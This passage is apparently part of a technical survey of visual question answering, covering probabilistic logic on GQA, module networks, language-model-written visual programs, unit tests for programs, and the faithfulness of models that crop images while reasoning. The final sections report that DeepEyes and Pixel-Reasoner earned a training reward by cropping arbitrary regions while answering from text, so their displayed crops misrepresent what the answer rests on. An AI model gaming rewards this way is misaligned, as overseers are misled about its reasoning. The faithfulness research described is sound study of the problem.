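Suppose the question is "Is there a red chair?" and one object has a 0.9 probability of being a chair and a 0.8 probability of being red. Multiplying these gives a 0.72 probability that it is a red chair. If a second object has a 0.05 probability of being a red chair, the probability of the answer "yes" is 1 − 0.28 × 0.95 ≈ 0.73.

Given the annotated scene graphs and the correct programs, this system answered 96% of GQA's validation questions correctly. Amizadeh and colleagues inspected the rest and found that nearly all involved mistakes in the annotations. They then replaced the scene graphs with a network that estimates the probabilities from an object detector's features. Still using the correct programs, the system scored 51.9% on a separate test set. When a trained generator wrote the programs, accuracy fell only to 51.5%. Nearly all the difficulty on GQA therefore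 lay in recognizing what the photographs showed, rather than in translating questions into programs.

Even when Santoro and colleagues gave a Relation Network the true list of CLEVR's objects, it got 3.6% of the questions wrong. NS-VQA's executor would make no mistakes on such a list if it had the right program. Exact reasoning can therefore improve results on CLEVR, where objects are easy to recognize, but it had little chance to help on GQA because the objects it worked with were so often wrong.

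Amizadeh and colleagues then split the test questions into those their logic-based method had answered correctly from the detector's features and those it had not. They tested MAC and LXMERT, which use the same features, on both groups.

| System | All questions | Logic was right | Logic was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 55.4% | 76.3% | 30.5% |
| LXMERT | 61.1% | 82.1% | 38.4% |

They treat the last column as a measure of reasoning that makes up for poor perception, and suggest that LXMERT does better because of its pretraining. But a system can also answer these questions by guessing. On those with two possible answers, MAC scored 58.8% and LXMERT 63.0%, while the question-only network in GQA's own tests scored 61.9% on questions of this kind. On open questions, MAC scored 18.1% and LXMERT 25.3%, compared with 22.7% for the question-only network. The sets of questions differ, so the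 comparison is rough, but these are roughly the scores to expect from systems that mostly guess when they can't make out the picture.

The middle column shows that LXMERT missed about 18% of the questions that plain logic could answer from the same features, which is evidence against its ability to reason. The logic may have got a few of those right by luck, but a perfect combination of the two systems would have scored about 70%, well above either alone.

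Amizadeh and colleagues also tried letting the rest of the question adjust the logic's probabilities, for example by raising the probability of "broken" in "broken wooden chair". Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 54.8%, but the whole gain came from questions with two possible answers, and the system got more of the easier ones wrong than before. The adjusted probabilities no longer reflect only what the detector found, so part of the gain required making the steps less readable.

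### Why researchers moved on

None of these studies asked researchers why they stopped building module networks. The experiments can show only which reasons would have been good ones.

The best documented reason is that programs no longer improved accuracy on CLEVR enough to justify the extra work they required. FiLM and MAC beat Johnson and colleagues' system without using programs, and the later systems that overtook MAC did so by less than a percentage point. Hudson and Manning criticize module networks for needing "brittle handcrafted parsers or expert demonstrations" and for their complicated training in stages.

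The closed list of operations was also a real handicap, as the questions that people wrote about CLEVR's images show.

| System | Trained on CLEVR only | After further training on people's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues, 18,000 programs | 54.0% | 66.6% |
| FiLM | 56.6% | 75.9% |
| MAC | 57.4% | 81.5% |

The comparison with FiLM is fairly well controlled because both teams froze the visual part and trained only the part that reads the question. The gap between the two systems was less than 3 points before this training and 9.3 points after it. Perez and colleagues attribute the gap to FiLM's freedom to adjust features in ways that no existing module covers. That is plausible for questions about shadows or the object farthest to the right. But part of the gap may exist because FiLM could learn from ordinary gradients, while the program generator depended on REINFORCE.

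Poor perception is well documented as the main source of errors on GQA. That this drove researchers away from programs is only an inference, but a reasonable one, since people work on better features when better reasoning can hardly raise the score. The role of pretraining is also inferred. LXMERT scored higher than MAC, but the two networks differ in design as well as in pretraining, and Amizadeh and colleagues only suggest that pretraining explains the gap. Their suggestion is more convincing because Aissa and colleagues' modules performed worse without LXMERT's vectors.

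People also say that module networks were displaced because they were awkward to run. Graphics processors are fastest when they apply the same operations to many examples at once, and a module network may need a different arrangement of modules for each question. There is little evidence that this was a cause. Hudson and Manning contrast MAC's "efficient" sequence of identical cells with the changing trees of module networks, but they don't measure the difference. They report that MAC passed FiLM's accuracy after 9.5 hours of training, compared with four days for FiLM, but FiLM also has a fixed structure, so something else must have made it slower. By 2018, the stack network had also removed the problem by running every module at every step.

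Doubts about the interpretability of module networks probably came too late to start the shift to end-to-end networks. The audit that found most modules unfaithful on photographs appeared in 2020, after FiLM, MAC and LXMERT. An earlier influence may have been that end-to-end networks were also being presented as interpretable. MAC, for example, produced attention maps and was described as transparent. Readers in Hu and colleagues' study found its displays less clear than a module network's, but they were not significantly worse at predicting its failures.

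### Was the structure unnecessary, or the test too easy?

One interpretation of this history is that explicit structure was never needed. The best support comes from CLEVR, where a network that sees only the question scores 47%, so FiLM and MAC can't have reached 98% by guessing from the question alone. FiLM needed the question to influence it at only one point. After training on Condition A of CoGenT, it scored 75.6% on Condition B, which pairs colours and shapes in new ways. This was slightly more than Johnson and colleagues' modules or the TbD-net scored, so having separate modules for "cube" and "cyan" gave almost no protection against confusing the two.

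The other interpretation is that networks could score well on the benchmarks by recognition and guessing, so the benchmarks couldn't show what structure was good for. GQA's results by type of question support this. On questions that compare two objects, the question-only network scored 57.8% and MAC, which was also given the picture, scored 60.0%, while people scored 93.1%. The picture added 16 points on open questions but only two on comparisons, where a program would seem most useful. And when CLOSURE did change the structure of the questions, FiLM's accuracy fell sharply.

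Each interpretation fits the dataset it draws on. Results on CLEVR show that a network can learn to combine familiar operations in familiar ways without having those operations specified, but results on CLOSURE show that this may help little when the combinations change. However, NS-VQA and the modules of Johnson and colleagues failed on some of the same CLOSURE questions, so using a program did not by itself solve the problem. GQA provides much less evidence about reasoning either way, because weak perception hid most of the differences.

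These scores are now of historical interest, because general multimodal models have replaced networks trained for a single dataset. High scores are still hard to interpret, since Asadi and colleagues' tests without images suggest that even a very good result on questions about pictures may depend heavily on the text.

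## Visual programs written by language models, from 2023

Programs returned to visual reasoning when large language models became good at writing code. In the new systems, a language model writes a program for each question, and the program calls existing detectors and question-answering models. Neither the program generator nor the modules are trained for the task.

VisProg and ViperGPT established the use of language models to write visual programs. VisProg, introduced in *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022), gives the language model GPT-3 about 20 example questions with hand-written programs, followed by a new question. GPT-3 then writes a program for the new question without receiving the picture. Each line calls one of 20 modules, such as `Loc` to locate an object, `Crop` to cut out part of the picture or `Vqa` to ask a question about it. *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick,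 2023) uses a similar model, Codex, to write ordinary Python. Codex receives a description of the available functions and examples of their use, but not the code inside them.

### Muffins for two children

One question given to ViperGPT is "How many muffins can each kid have for it to be fair?" The picture shows two children and eight muffins. ViperGPT's program amounts to four steps.

| Step | Value |
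|---|---|
| `find("muffin")` | eight crops of the picture |
| `find("kid")` | two crops |
| `len` of each list | 8 and 2 |
| `8 // 2` | 4 |

Codex translated "fair" into a division, and Python carried it out exactly. A reader can look at the image crops, check the counts and follow the arithmetic.

Even here, the program could have reached the right answer through a wrong step. The operator `//` drops the remainder, so if the detector had drawn two boxes around one muffin, the program would have computed 9 // 2 and still returned 4. If the detector had missed a muffin, the program would have computed 7 // 2 and returned 3.

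### Which old obstacles disappeared

Obtaining program labels is no longer a serious obstacle. Gupta and Kembhavi wrote programs for 31 GQA questions, while TbD-net was trained on about 700,000 annotated programs.

The vocabulary is also open, since `find` accepts any short noun phrase and Python supplies loops, sorting and arithmetic. A ViperGPT program can query a language model for facts. To find a drink without alcohol, it identifies each drink in the picture and queries GPT-3 about whether that drink contains any.

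The modules also no longer have to learn their functions from final answers. A detector that already recognizes dogs is under no training pressure to select only black ones when a later step filters by colour. This removes the main cause of role-swapping in the module networks that Subramanian and colleagues audited.

But the language model may lack information about what the modules can do. *Self-Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis* (2024) gives the example of a detector that can find a "white mug" but does poorly on a "microwaveable mug". Similarly, a question-answering model may answer "is the car blue?" correctly but fail on "is the car not blue?" A program can therefore be logically correct and still depend on a call that rarely works.

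The gains in accuracy on GQA were small. VisProg scored 50.5% on a selection of its questions, compared with 47.8% for ViLT, the question-answering model that VisProg calls. VisProg's score came from a majority vote over five programs per question; with a single program, it scored 48.2%. ViperGPT scored 48.1%, compared with 44.7% for BLIP-2, the model it uses for simple questions. LXMERT, trained on GQA, had reached about 60% in 2019. Programs helped more with locating objects from descriptions. On the RefCOCO dataset, ViperGPT scored 72.0%, compared with 55.0% for its detector alone.

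### Exact code around opaque calls

A language model now writes the program, but people still write the examples and choose the functions. The steps pass along image crops, boxes, words and numbers, which are mostly readable.

Surís and colleagues claim that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction". This is true of the code, as it was of NS-VQA's executor, but `find("muffin")` calls a neural network that may select something other than a muffin.

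Calls to a question-answering model leave a larger gap in the trace, because one call can contain the whole problem. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which uses VisProg's design, gives an example. The question is "Which kind of material is used to make the large door?" The program locates the large door, crops the picture to it and asks the question-answering model what material the door is made of. Apart from the cropping, the program only passes the question on. The model gave "glass" a probability of 0.318 and "wood" 0.317, so the program returned "glass", which was wrong. The trace shows that the two answers were nearly tied, but it doesn't show what in the cropped picture suggested glass.

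The crop keeps the model from using the rest of the picture, but the model can still guess from the wording of the question, as the networks in the first VQA tests did.

Visual programming systems may also fall back on an end-to-end model when the code crashes, as *PropTest* (2024) points out. The supplement to the conference version of *ViUniT* (2025), a study of program errors, gives scores with and without this fallback. Programs written by CodeLlama-7B, a small open model, answered 36.0% of a sample of GQA questions correctly when a crash counted as a wrong answer. The score was 44.8% when BLIP-2 answered in place of crashed programs, so about a fifth of those correct answers came from BLIP-2 alone. A reader who saw the code but not the crash would credit the program with these answers.

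Gupta and Kembhavi checked the steps in about 100 traces for each task. Wrong programs were the largest source of error on GQA and affected 16% of the samples. For sentences about pairs of photographs, the question-answering model was the weak point, and they estimated that a better one could raise accuracy by up to 24%.

They also used the traces to improve results. After seeing where a program had failed, a person could reword the instruction, for example by asking for the "most recent CEO of IBM" instead of the "CEO of IBM". Rewording raised the F1 score for labelling people and objects from 63.7% to 75.7%, and the accuracy of image edits from 59.8% to 66.4%. The experiment had no comparison group that reworded instructions after seeing only the final output, so part of the gain may have come from trying again.

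### Wrong programs behind right answers

Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured how often a right answer comes from a wrong program, and reported a rate of 33% in the abstract of *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*.

The figure comes from 100 programs that CodeLlama-7B wrote for GQA questions and that returned the right answer. The introduction says that only 33% of the programs were correct, but this must be a slip. It also says that 70% of the incorrect programs, or 23% of the total, needed significant rewriting, which is possible only if 33% were incorrect.

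According to the supplement, two people with at least three years of Python experience gave each program 0 if it was correct, 1 if it answered the question but had some issues, 2 if it was incorrect and 3 if it was unrelated to the question. The table groups the programs by what appears to be the average of the two grades. Its last column is for programs chosen using the unit tests described below.

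| Average grade | Single program | Chosen by unit tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or lower | 77% | 86% |
| Between 1 and 2 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 or higher | 14% | 5% |

The paper calls the first group "fully correct", although it can include programs that both graders found flawed. The 23% outside this group matches the share that needed significant rewriting. So most likely a third of the programs had some fault, just under a quarter had a serious one, and one in seven was simply wrong.

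These rates are rough. With 100 programs, the 95% interval around 23% runs from about 15% to 31%. The graders also often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.24, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, though it rose to 0.59 when the grades were reduced to two categories. Some of the faults were missing safety checks, such as not checking whether a list was empty before taking its first item, which is a fault in programming rather than reasoning. CodeLlama-7B is weak by current standards, and a better model would probably write fewer wrong programs.

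### Testing a program on invented pictures

As a remedy, Panagopoulou and colleagues adapted *unit tests* from software engineering, which run code on an input with a known correct output. A language model reads the question and writes descriptions of possible pictures, each with the correct answer for that picture. The system selects descriptions that cover every expected answer and differ from one another, and an image generator draws them. Each candidate program then runs on the generated pictures. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and a crash −0.1, and the system uses the program with the highest average.

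One published example has the question "Are there any plastic tables in the picture?", three programs and five tests.

| Program | What it checks | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | whether `find("plastic table")` returns anything | 3 |
| 2 | whether the picture contains anything plastic or any table | 3 |
| 3 | whether there is a table and "plastic" applies to it | 5 |

Program 2 has a logical error that would make it answer "yes" for a wooden table, though it would be right about a picture of a plastic one. Program 1 is logically sound but does no better, because its detector apparently accepts tables of any material. The tests therefore evaluate a program together with its modules, which helps in choosing an answer but doesn't separate bad logic from bad perception.

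Even the winning program has a fault that five tests were not enough to expose. It loops over the tables, but each time it checks the whole picture for a plastic table instead of checking the current crop. The loop only adds the requirement that there is at least one table.

The tests are also imperfect. Three people checked 300 of them and found 75% correct overall and 68% correct for GQA. The most common error was an object missing from the generated picture.

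Using five tests to choose among five programs raised CodeLlama-7B's accuracy on GQA from 36.0% to 49.3%, while voting, which takes the most common answer of the five programs, gave 42.5%. Most of the tests' lead over voting came from avoiding programs that crashed. When BLIP-2 answered in place of crashed programs, voting scored 49.1% and the tests still scored 49.3%. Better evidence for the tests is that the share of programs graded seriously faulty fell from 23% to 14%.

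Tests can also guide the training of the program writer. *Self-Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis* rewards programs that return the right answer, including those that are right by luck. Panagopoulou and colleagues instead rewarded programs for passing tests, without using any correct answers, and reported accuracy 1.3 points higher on average and fewer crashes. *PropTest* uses simpler checks, such as whether the answer to a question about colour is a colour. These catch some broken programs but can't catch Program 2, which always returns a proper "yes" or "no".

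### Making a program differentiable, December 2025

Wan and colleagues improved the vision models that a program calls, using only the final answers for training. Like NS-CL, their method, EVPG, keeps probabilities at each step instead of making a single choice, so gradients can pass through the program.

EVPG treats every variable in the program as a node in a graph, with arrows from the inputs of each step to its output. The weights of the vision models are nodes too. The probability that a question about a located object gets answer *j* is then

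*P*(*j*) = Σₖ *P*(box *k*) · *P*(*j* | crop *k*)

where *k* runs over the detector's candidate boxes. Logical operations combine these results with the same probability rules as in Amizadeh and colleagues' system.

In one example from the EVPG paper, the question is whether there is a laptop or a chair made of plastic. The correct answer is "yes", but the question-answering model gave a probability of only 0.30 that the laptop was plastic. Suppose it gave 0.10 for the chair. An ordinary program would treat both as "no" and return "no", without showing how close it was to "yes". EVPG calculates a probability of 1 − 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.37 for "yes", which training can raise. After training, the model gave 0.99 for the laptop.

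The table shows accuracy in percent with BLIP as the question-answering model and programs written by DeepSeek-V3. Open Images is a third set of questions about photographs.

| Dataset | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GQA | 51.0 | 54.7 |
| NLVR2 | 73.6 | 81.2 |
| Open Images | 44.9 | 64.9 |

The order of training mattered, as it did for NS-CL. Training first on programs that call a vision model once and working up to four calls gave 54.7% on GQA, compared with 53.3% without this order.

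A newer model, InternVL1.5, still scored lower on GQA when a program called it (56.3%) than when it answered the questions directly (63.2%). But training on GQA through programs carried over better to another dataset, Open Images, where the program version gained 4.1 points to reach 44.7% and the direct version gained 1.7 to reach 42.7%.

Wan and colleagues also inspected 100 examples from each dataset and found that most errors came from the vision models and very few from wrong programs. That suggests DeepSeek-V3 writes good programs, but it doesn't replace Panagopoulou and colleagues' count, because an analysis of wrong answers leaves out any wrong programs that happened to produce correct answers.

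### Could the modules swap roles again?

EVPG returns to the training signal used in older networks whose modules did one another's tasks. Wan and colleagues report answer accuracy, sample traces and causes of error, but these don't settle whether the same thing happens in EVPG, so the following is inference.

In the formula for *P*(*j*), if *j* is the right answer, increasing the probability of box *k* raises *P*(*j*) in proportion to *P*(*j* | crop *k*). A gradient that reaches the detector therefore favours whichever box leads the next model to the right answer, even if that box contains the wrong object. Suppose a program runs `Loc("dog")` and then checks whether the dog is black, and the answer in training is usually "yes". The detector could lower its loss by preferring black dogs. In the laptop example, the label "yes" also doesn't identify which object is plastic, so training raises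 the chair's probability along with the laptop's.

However, these models are already competent before this training, which changes only the last few layers of two components in BLIP. The question-answering model receives a crop and a short question, whereas the audited networks used vectors that already contained information from the whole sentence. The gain on Open Images also suggests that the models learned something reusable from training.

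In another experiment, Wan and colleagues scrambled some of the training programs by replacing modules or their inputs. With half of the programs scrambled, accuracy on GQA still rose by 2.6 points, compared with 3.7 when none were. They take this as evidence that the method tolerates bad programs. But part of the gain could also come from learning which answers are common in GQA, which wouldn't require the steps to make sense. Or the intact half may have been enough to produce the smaller gain. Scrambling all the programs would help to separate these explanations.

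Researchers could use GQA's annotated objects to test directly whether training changes what the modules do. They could score the boxes and the answers to intermediate questions before and after training. If final accuracy rose while those scores fell, the modules would have moved away from the tasks they are named for.

### Models that crop the picture as they reason

Many current multimodal models write their reasoning as text, and some also zoom in on parts of the picture. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2026) argues that longer written reasoning takes a lot of computation and is prone to contradictions and loops. It instead combines a vision-language model's perception with explicit symbolic programs. Researchers can change the written steps and image crops to test whether they affect the answer.

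Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, did this with DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models trained by reinforcement learning to use a zoom tool. They replaced each crop with one from the wrong place, made by shifting and resizing the original box until the overlap between the two fell below a threshold such as 0.1. The written reasoning stayed the same. In a second test, they kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert mistakes into the text. The effect of each change is

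effect = accuracy after the change − accuracy before it

Replacing the crops barely changed accuracy, and sometimes raised it slightly. Mistakes in the text changed accuracy much more. This was true of both models across the benchmarks tested.

A wrong crop would do far more damage in VisProg, where the question-answering model receives the crop instead of the full picture. In DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, the model still has the full picture and can answer from that. Ignoring a bad crop may then be sensible, but it also means the displayed crop isn't good evidence of what the answer was based on.

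The comparison between crops and text is uneven because a mistake inserted into the text can itself be a false conclusion, while a misplaced crop usually shows something irrelevant. The measure can also miss changes that cancel out. If ten right answers became wrong and ten wrong ones became right, the measured effect would be zero. A strong effect of the text shows only that the answer depends on it, not that the text describes the picture correctly.

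The pattern was the opposite for the image-generating systems in VBVR-Pro, so a result for one kind of system doesn't carry over to another.

Liu and colleagues blame the reward used in training, which encouraged the models to include crops but didn't check whether the crops were useful. A model could earn the reward by cropping any part of the image and then answering from its written reasoning. GPT-4o judged that many of the crops didn't contain enough information to answer the question, and that some had nothing to do with the model's answer.

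Their remedy adds a reward when a separate model can answer the question correctly from the crops alone, and another for keeping the crops small. Without the second reward, a crop of nearly the whole picture would be enough to get the first. They report much more faithful crops, with no need for hand-drawn boxes. But a crop can contain the answer without the model using it, so the swap test is still needed even when the crops' content scores better.

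Written steps need different checks. *Journey Before Destination* points out that only steps that describe the picture, such as "The cup is on the left", can be compared with it. That excludes a step like "so the answer must be B", although it may repeat an earlier mistake. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) asks a model for an explanation that mentions only the objects relevant to its decision, then asks for the answer and calculates the probability of each option. Probabilities are more sensitive than accuracy. If a change to the picture lowered the right answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.60, the model would still answer correctly, so Liu and colleagues' measure would record no effect.
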